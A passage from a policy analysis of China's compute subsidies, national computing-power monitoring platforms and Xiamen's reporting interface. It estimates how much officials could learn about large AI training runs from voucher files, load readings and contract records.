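A row like this, in a file with the company's name on it, identifies the developer, the model, the start and the length. The total FLOP is missing, but an official could calculate it in two ways. The A800 is an export version of the A100 with the same peak speed, so at 40% of peak the job's 3,663 chip-days come to

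3,663 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rule of six operations per parameter and token gives

6 × 56 billion × 5 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

The results differ by a factor of more than 20, far more than the two methods normally do. The commission evidently made up the numbers to show how to fill in the form. In a real application, a gap that size would suggest that the developer had misreported its tokens or that the chips had done very little work. The commission only instructs reviewers to compare the table with the logs, so it is unclear whether anyone calculates and compares the two results.

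Two practical limits affect what officials can learn from the applications. First, the commission takes applications in batches. The sample audit for 2026 covers January to March, but the first window opened on 8 May, so officials would have learned about a run that began in early January some four months later. Second, users can let their provider apply for them through the city's scheduling platform, and the commission published the job table as a template for those who apply themselves.

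### The caps against the cost of a large run

On H100s at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.02 million chip-hours. Rents depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. With an assumed price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, the bill is

7.02 million × 10 yuan = 70.2 million yuan.

It would be 35 million at 5 yuan and 140 million at 20 yuan. The next table uses the middle figure, and also shows how large a bill must be to qualify for the maximum subsidy and how much training that amount would buy.

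| Scheme | Maximum subsidy | Share of the 70.2 million yuan | Bill that earns the maximum | Training that bill buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 10 million yuan | 14% | 20 million yuan | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Xiamen | 1 million yuan | 1.4% | 2 million yuan | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Jiangxi | 1 million yuan | 1.4% | 5 million yuan | 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Beijing E-Town | 20 million yuan | 28% | 66.7 million yuan | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

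A developer could submit papers for a much larger run than the voucher cap covers, but it has no financial reason to. A company that splits its rental into several contracts can collect Shenzhen's full 10 million yuan by documenting little more than a quarter of a 10^25 FLOP run. Only in E-Town would a developer have to submit nearly the whole bill to get the maximum. If compute cost 20 yuan per chip-hour, however, bills for the same amount would cover only half the run.

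Xiamen's scheme was clearly not meant for training on this scale. The city budgeted at most 50 million yuan a year for all companies combined, less than the cost of a single run of this size. It also had little public computing capacity, 2,660 PFLOPS in April 2026, according to China Services Info's *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026). If that is an FP16 figure, all the city's public chips working together would need about 109 days to complete 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak.

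Beijing's voucher recipients seem to include larger users. If the subsidies account for the whole 15% saving that Xinhua reported, the recipients' bills came to roughly 4.7 billion yuan, or 47 million per firm over two to three years. That average is crude, but some of the firms must have been renting on a large scale. The city's 2026 application instructions also cater to large users, because one of the four routes to a voucher requires computing contracts worth at least 20 million yuan. Another route is for models that developers have newly filed or registered since 1 January 2026. An application file from that route would link a rental bill to a specific model that regulators already know about.

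### Developers who never appear

The schemes in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Jiangxi and Beijing all exclude rentals from an affiliated provider. Beijing's definition is the strictest: the two sides may not share revenue, directors or senior managers, and neither may own any part of the other, directly or indirectly. The rule is clearly meant to prevent fraud, since two companies with the same owner could invoice each other for computing that nobody used. But it also keeps some of the most important developers out of the records. Alibaba, for instance, could not claim vouchers for training its Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud. Companies that use their own chips are also missing, because they have no rental bill to submit.

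The preference for smaller firms has weakened, at least in Shenzhen. The bureau's 2024 guide capped vouchers at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. By late 2025 the bureau had dropped the distinction and raised the cap to 10 million. A medium-sized developer with a substantial training budget now has good reason to apply.

A developer that wants to keep a run quiet can still pay the full price without applying for a voucher. On the assumptions above, that would cost it at most 14% of the bill in Shenzhen. Vouchers can therefore confirm that some runs took place, but a missing application is no evidence that a company isn't training.

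Xinhua did not name the Beijing recipients, and it is unclear whether they include any leading model developer. Names may be easier to find in Shenzhen and Jiangxi, where officials must publish proposed awards before paying them. Large developers can also benefit as sellers. Shanghai's "model vouchers" subsidise companies that buy access to someone else's model, and the commission's sample audit lists products from MiniMax and SenseTime, two well-known Chinese developers. Those records would contain the number of tokens customers bought, which measures how much they used a finished model.

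### Checks against fraud

Because they are paying out public money, the cities verify far more than the national surveys did. Shanghai requires an outside accountant to compare the claim with contracts, company books and bank statements, and makes applicants repay the subsidy if it later finds a violation. Shenzhen puts dishonest applicants on a list of research-integrity offenders and can bar them from public funding for a time. It also rejects claims where total public subsidies exceed 50% of the contract. The Shenzhen bureau's 2024 registration form required providers joining the scheme to prove their capacity with purchase contracts and invoices. In Jiangxi, officials can ask the provider to confirm that the rental and use were genuine, and a provider that supplies false evidence is liable too.

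In all these checks, reviewers test whether each claimed job took place, because a company that wants a bigger subsidy has a motive to exaggerate how many chips it used and for how long. A regulator of large training runs would worry about underreporting, such as a developer that reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP after using 2 × 10^25. Shanghai's reviewers would find every row of that developer's table in its logs but miss the jobs it had left out, unless they compared the table with everything the provider had billed.

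### Where the files go

The published voucher rules in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jiangxi do not require local officials to forward application files to MIIT, the National Data Administration or the Cyberspace Administration, though they do not prevent those agencies from asking for them. In Shanghai, district officials check an application and pass it to the city's commission. In Shenzhen, the city's bureau makes the decision itself. In Jiangxi, the provincial big data centre reviews the application first, and the provincial development and reform commission then reviews it with other provincial bodies.

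Jiangxi could pass the data on most easily, because users and providers register on its provincial scheduling platform and submit their contracts and payment records there. Shanghai is instead building links to collect data on computing capacity. In 2026 its data bureau and telecoms regulator cited the national network policy of 2023 when they invited computing providers to join the city's monitoring and scheduling platform and report the type and scale of their resources. The national platforms are also set up to collect capacity data.

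Matching a voucher application to a computing centre can also be difficult, because users apply to the government where they operate, while the register and the census describe the place where the chips are. Shanghai did not restrict where the rented chips could be, so a Shanghai developer could train a model in Hohhot and claim the voucher in Shanghai. The Shanghai commission would then hold the job table, and officials in Inner Mongolia would know the building and its power supply. Someone in Beijing would have to request the job table to connect the two.

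## The national monitoring platforms of 2025 and 2026

Officials in Beijing can learn a good deal about computing centres without asking provinces for their files. The National Data Administration and MIIT each have a platform that receives data electronically from across the country. MIIT is also adding a network of regional exchanges, which it calls interconnection nodes, where customers can find and rent capacity under separate rules. News reports often treat the three systems as one, since their names are nearly interchangeable and officials present all of them as parts of a single national computing network.

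| System | Who is in charge | Who connects | What flows upward | Latest published reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National monitoring and scheduling platform | National Data Administration, with a test system at Pengcheng Laboratory | Centres in the ten hub clusters and some other regions | Location, capacity, workload, utilisation | About 70% of AI capacity |
| China Computing Platform | MIIT, through CAICT | Provincial platforms and "key computing companies" | Yearly register entries, automated data on resources and their operation | All 31 provinces |
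| Interconnection nodes | MIIT and its provincial telecoms regulators | Providers that sell capacity to outside customers | Identifiers, "business information" | 17 regional nodes approved |

MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), the action plan behind the nodes, also lists the National Supercomputing Internet among the existing systems that should adopt MIIT's technical standards. The National Supercomputing Internet is a separate service for renting time at supercomputing centres.

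### The data administration's platform in Shenzhen

The test system for the national monitoring and scheduling platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, describe a screen there showing real-time data on computing resources across the country. The system covers the ten clusters in the eight hubs and some centres elsewhere. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that scheduling depends on real-time data on where resources are, how much work they have and how heavily customers use them.

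Workload and utilisation readings are much more useful than a count of racks. Suppose the load at a centre with 10,000 chips rises from 30% to 95% on 1 March and stays there until the end of April. A large training run would produce that pattern, whereas traffic from chatbot users usually drops at night. An official could reasonably suspect one, but would still need the centre's contracts to find out whose it was. Deng did not mention customers' names among the data on the screen.

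It is unclear whether any centre has a legal duty to connect. Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invite computing providers to apply, and their June 2026 call for partners set a deadline of 15 June. Successful applicants normally commit for at least a year. In return, the city introduces them to customers and may give them funding, depending on results. These terms are much more attractive to a provider with spare chips than to a company whose chips are already fully used.

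The same call confirms that the data administration's system and MIIT's nodes are separate, even within one city. It lists one telephone number for questions about Shanghai's monitoring and scheduling platform and another for the Yangtze River Delta interconnection platform. The second number belongs to the city's telecoms regulator, which answers to MIIT.

### From ten provinces to thirty-one

CAICT and industry partners have been developing the China Computing Platform since 2017, under MIIT's guidance. It contains the register in which operators enter every centre above 100 standard racks, and a "computing supermarket" where providers advertise chips and models for rent. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) describes the platform as a joint project of central and local governments, state-owned enterprises and private investors.

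MIIT's platform collects much of its data through the provinces' own platforms. Ten of these joined at a ceremony on 23 August 2025: Jiangsu, Shandong, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Henan, Shanxi, Qinghai, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Liaoning. The ten did not include Beijing or Guangdong, which both have major AI developers. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Gansu were also absent, though they are three of the four regions where planners wanted to send work that can wait, such as training. The plan at the time was to connect 20 provinces by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028.

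In January 2026, MIIT brought the deadline forward by about two years. 李 (2026), in a financial newspaper, gives the title of its order as 关于全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作的通知, a notice on automated monitoring of the state of computing power. The notice required all 31 provinces and the "key computing companies" to have automated monitoring of their computing resources by the end of 2026. According to state television's summary, carried by Huanqiu, MIIT divided the regions and companies into two batches and told them to work through the China Computing Platform, set up checks on data quality and improve their analysis of the results.

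The summary does not list the key companies or the indicators they report. If the indicators cover only the number and type of chips, automated reporting adds little to the yearly register except more recent figures. If they include hourly utilisation for each centre, officials could notice the 60-day load that a census on a single date would miss. The "key computing companies" might be only the telecom operators and cloud providers that sell capacity, or they might also include developers with large clusters for their own use. If those developers are included, the platform would cover some of the most important training sites in the country.

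Automation improves the frequency of the data more than its accuracy, because the figures still come from the operator's own software, even though operators no longer type them in once a year. That software could count a chip as busy because a customer has reserved it, or because a program is occupying its memory without calculating anything. MIIT's quality checks could catch such errors if inspectors compare the readings with electricity use, but the summary does not explain how the checks work.

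MIIT again stated an industrial purpose, saying that provinces and companies should use the results to adjust where they put computing power and what kind they offer.

### The announcement of September 2026

In September 2026, organisers of a computing conference in Langfang, near Beijing, announced that the China Computing Platform had achieved integrated nationwide monitoring. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said that all 31 provincial platforms had joined and that officials could now determine how much computing power the country has, follow its general condition and monitor its operation.

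Every province now has a link to the national platform, but some centres may not be linked to their province's platform. A province could count as connected once its platform began sending data, even if half of its private centres had yet to join. Neither Xinhua nor the People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026), a newspaper under MIIT, gave the share of centres or chips that send data. Neither mentioned the key companies, although MIIT had given them the same deadline as the provinces.

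The National Data Administration reports its progress as a share of capacity, while MIIT reports a number of provinces, so the two measures cannot be compared. It is also unclear whether their platforms exchange data.

MIIT's platform appears to receive much more than yearly forms. According to the announcement, it had accumulated several billion monitoring records. If 1,000 centres had sent three billion records over one year, each centre would have sent one roughly every ten seconds. That is too fast for manual entry, so most of the records must come from machines. However, the total could include repeated readings of the same few indicators, and readings that only show whether a server is switched on would reveal nothing about training, however many there were.

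The supermarket also grew from just over 1,000 corporate users and 100 providers at the end of July 2025 to more than 10,000 users and 200 providers by September 2026, when it offered some 2,000 products and 300 models. Orders placed there would give the platform's operators customer data. But a developer that needs thousands of chips for two months will probably negotiate directly with a centre or a cloud company, as large buyers do in most markets.

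The People's Posts and Telecommunications News lists policymaking, regulation of the industry and innovation as uses for the data. MIIT could therefore use the platform to regulate the industry without going beyond the platform's announced purposes. MIIT's immediate plans concern scheduling. The newspaper expects the platform to go on to direct computing jobs between regions, and MIIT's new five-year plan for the sector calls for more automated monitoring and better matching of supply with demand. The State Council, China's cabinet, recently asked for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, according to the Economic Information Daily (2026).

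### How capacity enters an interconnection node

MIIT's nodes are the newest of the three systems and have the most detailed public design. In February 2026 the ministry's telecoms regulation bureau ordered them built under a scheme it calls "1+M+N", which consists of one national node, already in service, and an open-ended number of regional and industry nodes. On 20 August 2026 MIIT chose Beijing and 16 other provinces for the regional nodes and told them to speed up the work, so many of the procedures below may not yet be running everywhere.

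MIIT's construction plan for the nodes describes the process. For example, a company in Beijing might have 5,000 AI chips for rent.

1. The provider registers with the node's service centre, which is the public entrance to the system, and the service centre verifies it.
2. The identifier management system gives the provider's resources a unique code.
3. After filing with the national node, the code enters a regional library and the chips can go on the market.
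4. The resource aggregation system connects to the provider through a standard interface. It exchanges data with the national node, which builds up a picture of resources in all regions.
5. A customer asks the service centre for 5,000 chips for 60 days. The service centre searches the aggregation system for suitable chips and a separate selection system for network connections.
6. A company with a licence from the node to resell or schedule capacity passes the job to the provider and makes sure it runs.
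7. The node collects monitoring information from the businesses involved and sends it to the national node.

MIIT wants to use the information in the last step for "whole-process management" of the computing market. This goes beyond an inventory because it extends from a provider's registration to the services that customers build.

### What the identifier identifies

MIIT specifies in its action plan that the code should describe a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Codes can apply to AI chips, ordinary servers, supercomputers, virtual machines and software interfaces. The code therefore identifies the resource for sale, not the job running on it. If one developer rented the 5,000 chips in March and another rented them in June, the code could stay the same.

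Officials could still use the identifier to quickly match records that are currently hard to link, such as a Shanghai voucher file and the register entry of a centre in Hohhot. MIIT would first have to extend it to vouchers and the register. The identifier would also help prevent double counting when several resellers advertise the same chips.

The action plan also calls for the nodes to provide measurement, statistics and "trusted verification", and encourages outside organisations to assess the reliability of computing services. Customers need this information to check that they received the chip-hours they paid for. A regulator could use the same measurements to estimate the size of a training run if they covered the whole job and recorded the type of chip.

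### The safety monitoring system

The part of the node that looks most like supervision is the "operational safety monitoring system". It gathers business information in real time through gateways that read the identifiers. The information comes from four sides:

- resources, meaning the centres and other providers of computing power
- platforms, which handle registration and trading
- scheduling, which covers the companies that distribute jobs and make sure they run
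- applications, which include AI services, scientific computing and cloud phones sold to end users

In the example, the resource side might show that 5,000 chips were in use, while the scheduling side might hold the customer's order. The application side would probably add nothing during training, because the new model has no users yet. Anyone able to combine the resource and scheduling information would have most of the customer data for the run, including the customer's name if it was in the order.

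"Safety" here refers to the computing service. MIIT says in the action plan it wants to monitor the operation, security, performance and quality of facilities and services so that scheduling runs smoothly. The plan does not mention dangerous abilities in the models customers train. A training run could pass every such check and still produce a model that worried the Cyberspace Administration.

The construction plan does not define "business information", which could cover anything from whether a service is online to the customer's name. The action plan says market rules should include privacy requirements, which might keep some customer details out of the data feed. The technical specifications that providers must follow when they connect determine what information they must share.

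### Which parts regulators build

MIIT divides a node between the state and companies. The division matters because whoever operates a database usually decides who can search it.

| Part of the node | Who builds it at a regional node | Who builds it at an industry node |
|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Companies, under local telecoms and industry officials | Companies |
| Resource aggregation | Companies, under local telecoms and industry officials | Companies |
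| Computing selection | Companies, under local telecoms and industry officials | Companies |
| Identifier management | Local telecoms regulator | Not part of the node |
| Operational safety monitoring | Local telecoms regulator | Not part of the node |
| Protection against attacks and faults | No builder named | Companies |

The provincial telecoms regulators build both the identifier system and the monitoring system. MIIT calls this their regulatory function and describes the company-built parts as market services. A regulator would therefore not have to ask a marketplace operator for identifier records or the monitoring feed, but it would still depend on companies for the information that enters those systems.

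Industry nodes have no monitoring system of their own, but they must connect to a regional node and accept local supervision. Under Shanghai's March 2026 notice on industry nodes, the builder needs registered capital of at least 50 million yuan. The operator must have no record of serious dishonesty in the past three years and, unless it is a public institution, must hold a telecoms licence. Shanghai would normally accept one node per industry, and MIIT makes the final choice. Applicants had six days from the date of the notice, so the city probably had candidates in mind.

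### Only capacity for outside customers

All of this applies to public computing resources, the capacity that a company offers to outside customers. MIIT repeats the term throughout the action plan. It wants the leading computing companies to have connected their public resources by the end of 2026, and most public capacity in the country to follow common standards by 2028. MIIT set no such targets for machines that a company keeps for its own use.

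The restriction follows from the action plan's purpose. In its explanation of the plan, MIIT's telecoms regulation bureau says it wants to solve three problems: low utilisation, the difficulty of combining different chips and sites, and poor matching of supply with demand. A company that keeps 50,000 chips busy with its own models has none of these problems, so connecting its chips would do little for MIIT's market.

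Many large companies have some chips that the scheme covers and others that it doesn't. For example, a cloud company with 100,000 chips might offer 60,000 of them to customers, and the other 40,000 would fall outside the scheme. The company could also take 20,000 chips off the market for two months to train its own model. An official watching the node would notice that the company had less to sell, but could only guess why.

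Usage figures give a rough idea of how small the public part may be. 李 reports that public AI computing services had reached 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025, where one card-hour is one accelerator card in use for one hour. If this is a total for the whole year, an average of about 160,000 cards were in use. Even if every card were as fast as an H100, they would provide about 159 EFLOPS. National AI capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which summarises a National Data Administration report. The public cards in use would therefore equal about a tenth of year-end national capacity, or a somewhat larger share of the year's average.

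That estimate may be too low, because the count of card-hours seems incomplete. 李 also puts the market for AI computing services at more than 130 billion yuan. Dividing that by the number of card-hours gives over 92 yuan per card-hour, far above a plausible chip rental price of 5 to 20 yuan. Either the market figure includes many other services or the card-hours leave out a lot of rentals. The figures support the view that much AI computing happens outside public services, but they don't show how much.

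MIIT hopes to bring very large training jobs into the scheme. The action plan calls for scheduling jobs that use 10,000 cards and for training on clusters of up to 100,000 cards of different makes. If each card had a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieved 40% of it, 100,000 of them would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. A developer without its own cluster could then arrange one of the world's larger runs through public channels, and the node would have records of the order. But fast chips in a mixed cluster often have to wait for slow ones, so developers that can afford a uniform cluster will usually prefer it.

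### How much of the country's capacity is connected

The most useful coverage figures concern the National Data Administration's platform. At a conference session in Fuzhou on 28 April 2026, officials put national AI capacity at 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March, and said that the platform had connected 1.37 million of them, or "about 72%" (CGTN (2026) reported the figures). The rounded numbers give

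1.37 ÷ 1.88 = 72.9%.

Rounding explains the small difference, since the exact share could be anywhere between 72.4% and 73.3%.

The two figures almost certainly use the same number format. CGTN specifies FP16 only for the national total, but officials expressed the connected capacity as a percentage of that total, which would make no sense if one figure were in FP16 and the other in FP8. The total also agrees with the 1,882 EFLOPS that The Star attributed to MIIT. It is less certain that the two figures have the same date. If the connected figure was from late April, about a month newer than the total, the real share was lower, at 67% to 69%, because national capacity was growing by 100 to 170 EFLOPS a month.

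On the official figures, the capacity outside the platform was

1.88 million − 1.37 million = 510,000 PFLOPS, or 510 EFLOPS.

A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 60 days at 40% of peak speed needs a cluster of 48,200 PFLOPS. The unconnected capacity could hold about ten such runs at once, or just over a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP. The number of 10^26 FLOP runs falls to five if the chips reach 20% of peak speed, and rises to 31 if they reach 60% and the runs last 120 days.

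These are upper limits. A training run needs its chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, and some of the 510 EFLOPS must be in centres too small to host one. The number of large runs that could fit depends on how many of the biggest sites have stayed outside the platform, which the published figures do not show.

Some of the unconnected capacity must have been in the eight hubs. They held more than 80% of national capacity, or at least 1.504 million PFLOPS, but the platform had connected only 1.37 million in total, including some centres outside the hubs. That leaves at least 134,000 PFLOPS unconnected in the hubs, enough for two or three clusters of the 10^26 size. This is more than a quarter of the country's unconnected capacity, and it is in the regions where planners have concentrated their attention. One likely reason is that each hub is a large region, while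 the platform focuses on the ten clusters marked out inside them. A company's data centre in a Beijing suburb, for example, is in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub but not in the Zhangjiakou cluster.

The gap has probably grown since then. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reported on 1 August that the platform had connected about 70% of the country's AI computing resources. The next table applies that share to the two official totals for June.

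| National total | Size | Connected share | Outside the platform | Clusters of the 10^26 size that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 EFLOPS | 73% | 510 EFLOPS | 10.6 |
| End of June 2026, MIIT | 2,185 EFLOPS | 70% | 656 EFLOPS | 13.6 |
| End of June 2026, National Data Administration | 2,400 EFLOPS | 70% | 720 EFLOPS | 14.9 |

If the newspaper simply rounded down the spring figure, June's share is uncertain. But to keep the gap from widening, the platform would have had to connect new centres faster than companies built them.

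Some machines may also be missing from both agencies' counts. Officials calculate coverage as a share of the national total, so a cluster missing from that total does not lower the percentage. If the true total for March had been a fifth larger, the platform would have covered 61% of it. CAICT's older comparison of server shipments with facilities suggests that an omission of this size is quite possible.

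### Finding a large run among the connected centres

A very large run should be fairly easy to locate if it uses capacity connected to the platform. According to CCPIT's summary, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities. If they account for the 1.37 million PFLOPS, the average facility has about 1,200 PFLOPS. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 60 days would take four average facilities, and a run of 10^26 would take 40, so only facilities far above the average could host either in one place. The data administration counted 42 large AI clusters nationwide in its report for 2025, so officials would have only a few dozen sites to watch.

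Monitoring large training runs might require no new equipment. An analyst at Pengcheng could list the sites with more than 4,820 PFLOPS, select those where the load had stayed high for a month, and ask each operator who was using the chips. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the operator's answer. A cloud company might have thousands of customers at one site, and their combined steady demand could resemble one long run. A company might also spread its training over several sites, so that each would stand out less.

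### Monitored capacity and schedulable capacity

The platform only needs a centre's readings to monitor it, but to schedule work there it must also be able to send jobs that the centre will accept. CCPIT reports that the platform could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS. This was 6.9% of the national total at the end of 2025 and about 8% of the capacity the platform had connected by spring 2026. The English summary calls the system a "trial and verification platform", but its functions match those of the test system at Pengcheng Laboratory.

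The difference affects what officials learn about customers. A reading might show that a centre's chips were 95% busy, but a scheduling platform also needs details of each job. Zhang Huawei, who manages such a platform at the telecom operator China Mobile, told Wang and Wu that jobs should go to different places according to their urgency, budget and chip requirements. A record of these details could show an official that a particular customer had asked for 5,000 chips for 60 days, but it need not include the number of parameters or training tokens.

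The schedulable capacity could support two runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or 22 of 10^25, if no other customer were using it. But a developer that needs the same thousands of chips every day for two months would probably prefer a fixed contract with a centre, and the platform would then receive only the centre's readings.

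## What one city's reporting interface would show of a training run

A centre's load readings are far more useful to an official when they come with the customer's name. Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, designed its local scheduling platform to receive both. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a specification for programmers who connect computing centres to the platform, lists every field in the reports. From that list, we can work out what an official could learn about a training run if centres filled in the fields as intended.

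### What a centre sends

A connected centre sends a daily report on its equipment, customers and load:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Resource pools | Identifier, name |
| Servers | Identifier, name, pool, processors and memory, or capacity for storage servers |
| AI cards | Identifier, server, brand, model, speed |
| Customers | Company name, social credit code, industry |
| Rented capacity | PFLOPS rented by each customer that day, split into domestic and Nvidia chips |
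| Sales | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers that month |
| Centre-wide status | "Usage rates" for AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and storage |
| Customer load | 24 hourly readings per customer for AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, the AI chips' own memory and network bandwidth |

The social credit code is the national registration number of a Chinese company or institution. An official could use it to tell apart two firms with similar names or to find the same firm in another city's records.

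Centres report contracts separately. Each entry has a contract number, the customer's name and code, the price, the signing, start and end dates, a code for the "computing scenario" and a free-text description. Centres also upload files with the contract number in each file name. If they upload the contract itself, an official can read whatever the two sides wrote about the work.

These records are much more detailed than the national census, which collected the number of chips at each facility. In Xiamen every card would have its own entry, and officials would get customer data without waiting for anyone to apply for a subsidy. They could also get it sooner than Shanghai's voucher reviewers, who might hear about a January job in May. In the sample program that comes with the specification, a centre reports the previous day's figures, so a rental that began on 1 March could show up on 2 March.

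Centres encrypt and sign each report, so the platform can detect whether someone altered it in transit, but the signature does not prove that the centre's software counted correctly.

### From hourly readings to a total

Suppose a company rents 2,000 PFLOPS from 1 March to 29 April, which is 60 days, and the hourly readings show its chips 90% busy throughout. An official could add up the records like this:

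1. Find the capacity the company rented on 1 March. It is 2,000 PFLOPS, or 2 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. Multiply by the first hourly reading, 90%, and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. The result is 6.48 × 10^21 FLOP.
3. Do the same for the other 23 readings and add them up, which gives 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP for the day.
4. Repeat for all 60 days, or 1,440 readings. The total is 9.33 × 10^24 FLOP.

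The official would match the rental record to the hourly readings using the company's social credit code and the date. The hourly entries give only the number of the hour, so the date has to come from the report's time stamp.

The total is an upper bound because it counts every busy chip as running at peak speed. Applying the usual 20% to 60% of peak to the busy hours gives 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that range already allows for idle time, the official should not also multiply by the 90%, and the result is 2.1 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

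Even this upper bound depends on which number format the "2,000 PFLOPS" figure uses, which the specification does not state. FP16 is most likely, since the Xiamen data bureau's guide to AI subsidies for 2023 uses it to measure the capacity of new AI centres. If the company trains in FP8 at twice the speed, every total doubles.

| Speed while busy | Total if the company trains in FP16 | Total if it trains in FP8 at twice the speed |
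|---|---|---|
| 100% of peak (upper bound) | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 60% of peak | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% of peak | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 20% of peak | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

An official who knew that the company trained in FP16 could rule out a run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An FP8 run would exceed it only if the chips were unusually efficient. The run could not reach 10^26 FLOP in either format.

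The method gives a less useful answer at larger sites. If 10,000 H100s ran for the same 60 days, again 90% busy, the upper bound in FP16 would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the likely range would be 9.2 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of that range is above the European threshold, but the lower end is below it.

Reported card speeds are another source of error. When a manufacturer gives a range for a card's speed, the centre must enter the highest value. The specification's examples list Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo at 280 trillion operations a second in one place and 200 trillion in another. The programmers probably made up both numbers, but if a real centre made the same mistake when calculating its customers' rented capacity from card speeds, the total would change by 40%.

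An official could use the contract price as a rough check on the size of the rental. The company's rental equals roughly 2,000 H100s for 1,440 hours, which would cost about 29 million yuan at an assumed 10 yuan per chip-hour. If the contract price were 3 million yuan, the official would have good reason to ask whether the customer had really rented that much.

### Telling training from other work

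The calculation gives the amount of computing, whatever its purpose. An official would have to look at how the readings changed over time to judge whether the computing was training.

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same job. Each chip processes its share of the data, the chips exchange results, and they all start the next step. This cycle repeats day and night, so the hourly load should stay high and nearly flat. Use of the chips' own memory should also stay steady, because it holds the model and the values needed to update it. Storage use might rise in steps as the developer saves copies of the unfinished model.

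Chatbot traffic falls at night, and the sample data in the Xiamen specification happen to follow that pattern. One invented customer's chips are 95% busy at hour 10 and 45% busy at hour 24, with an average of about 75%. An official who saw this pattern every day would probably guess that the customer was running a service for the public or for office workers. The sample doesn't show how the other readings would vary, because chip memory use stays at 65% and network use at 42.3% for all 24 hours.

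Network readings are hard to interpret because the specification has a single field for network bandwidth and does not define which connection it measures. Training produces heavy traffic between servers inside the centre but needs little traffic to or from outside while it runs. If the field measures the internal network, a high reading would suggest training. If it measures the centre's link to the internet, training would show up as heavy chip use with little network traffic.

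Interruptions may be a better clue to training than the average load. *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单* (MIIT, 2025), a list of technical challenges for research teams, sets a target of at least 30 days' stable training on 10,000 cards, with at least 95% of the time spent training effectively. A 30-day run could therefore lose up to 36 hours and still meet the target. One fault can stop every chip working on a shared job, so the customer's whole load might drop and recover suddenly, which chatbot traffic rarely does. However, a short stop could disappear in an hourly average, and the specification does not define whether a reading is an average or a single measurement.

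Several other kinds of work could produce the same steady load:

- A company might be processing a backlog of documents with a finished model, or generating text to train another one.
- A research group might keep a queue of small experiments, so that a new one starts whenever chips become free.
- A reseller might divide the capacity among hundreds of users whose demand evens out.
- A developer might answer users' questions during the day and train at night on the same chips.

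Because the developer in the last case would be training only part of the time, the official's total would be too high. MIIT's challenge is to build a platform for both training and running models, so this mixed use may become more common.

The size of the rental gives a little information about its purpose. The few hundred PFLOPS that CAICT considers enough for fine-tuning can also train smaller models, with about ten billion parameters or fewer. A customer renting 2,000 PFLOPS has more than it needs for those models, so it could be training a larger one, but it might also be running a popular product for many users. The interface shows the company's name, so an official could ask the company what it is doing.

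### What the records leave out

Xiamen's interface has no field for the job or the model. If a company trained three models one after another, it would appear as one customer with a steady load, and the official's total would cover all three. If it trained one model while running a chatbot on other chips, the records would show a single set of averages for both. Two jobs of equal size, one keeping its chips 95% busy and the other 85%, would look the same as one job at 90%.

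The customer records also don't identify which cards each customer uses. Every card has an identifier that links it to a server, and every server belongs to a pool, but a customer's entry contains only a number of PFLOPS and the split between domestic and Nvidia chips. An official cannot tell whether a company's cards are all in one pool, which would make a single large run more plausible. The official might still be able to infer which cards a very large customer uses. If a centre has 2,100 PFLOPS of domestic chips and one company rents 2,000 of them, that company must be using nearly all of those cards.

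The scenario codes in the contract report don't identify model training either. The 13 codes cover transport, manufacturing, healthcare, government, finance, education, culture and tourism, cities, commerce, supply chains, agriculture, the ocean and industrial parks, and there is no code for "other". A centre that rented chips to the developer of a general language model would have to choose an industry that didn't fit or explain the work in the description.

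The omission is odd because the city knew that some customers would be training models. The city government's general office set up compute vouchers partly to help companies with the cost of developing and training large models (厦门市人民政府办公厅, 2024). The designers may have based the codes on how the city promotes its computing services. China Services Info describes the Siming Intelligent Computing Center, the city's main public facility, as serving 12 sectors with 45 "application scenarios".

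In a 2025 call for AI projects, the Fujian provincial government's industry department offered subsidies to AI companies that bought computing power directly from a provider to develop and train models. An approved application could therefore separately confirm that a company was paying for training, while the Xiamen platform would show when its chips were busy. Someone would have to match the two records by the company's name or code.

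Officials would also have to combine records if a developer split its rental. Two subsidiaries could each rent 1,000 PFLOPS at the same centre and use the combined capacity for one training run. They would have different social credit codes, so the platform would show two medium-sized customers. An official might notice that both rentals started on the same day and that their load rose and fell together, and could then look up who owned the two companies. A developer that rented through a reseller would be harder to find, because the centre would report only the reseller.

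Splitting a run between cities is harder, because the chips have to exchange results over long distances. It would also hide more, since officials in each city would see only their own part. Someone with access to both cities' platforms could combine the parts if both platforms recorded the same company code and the hourly load.

### Rented chips and busy chips

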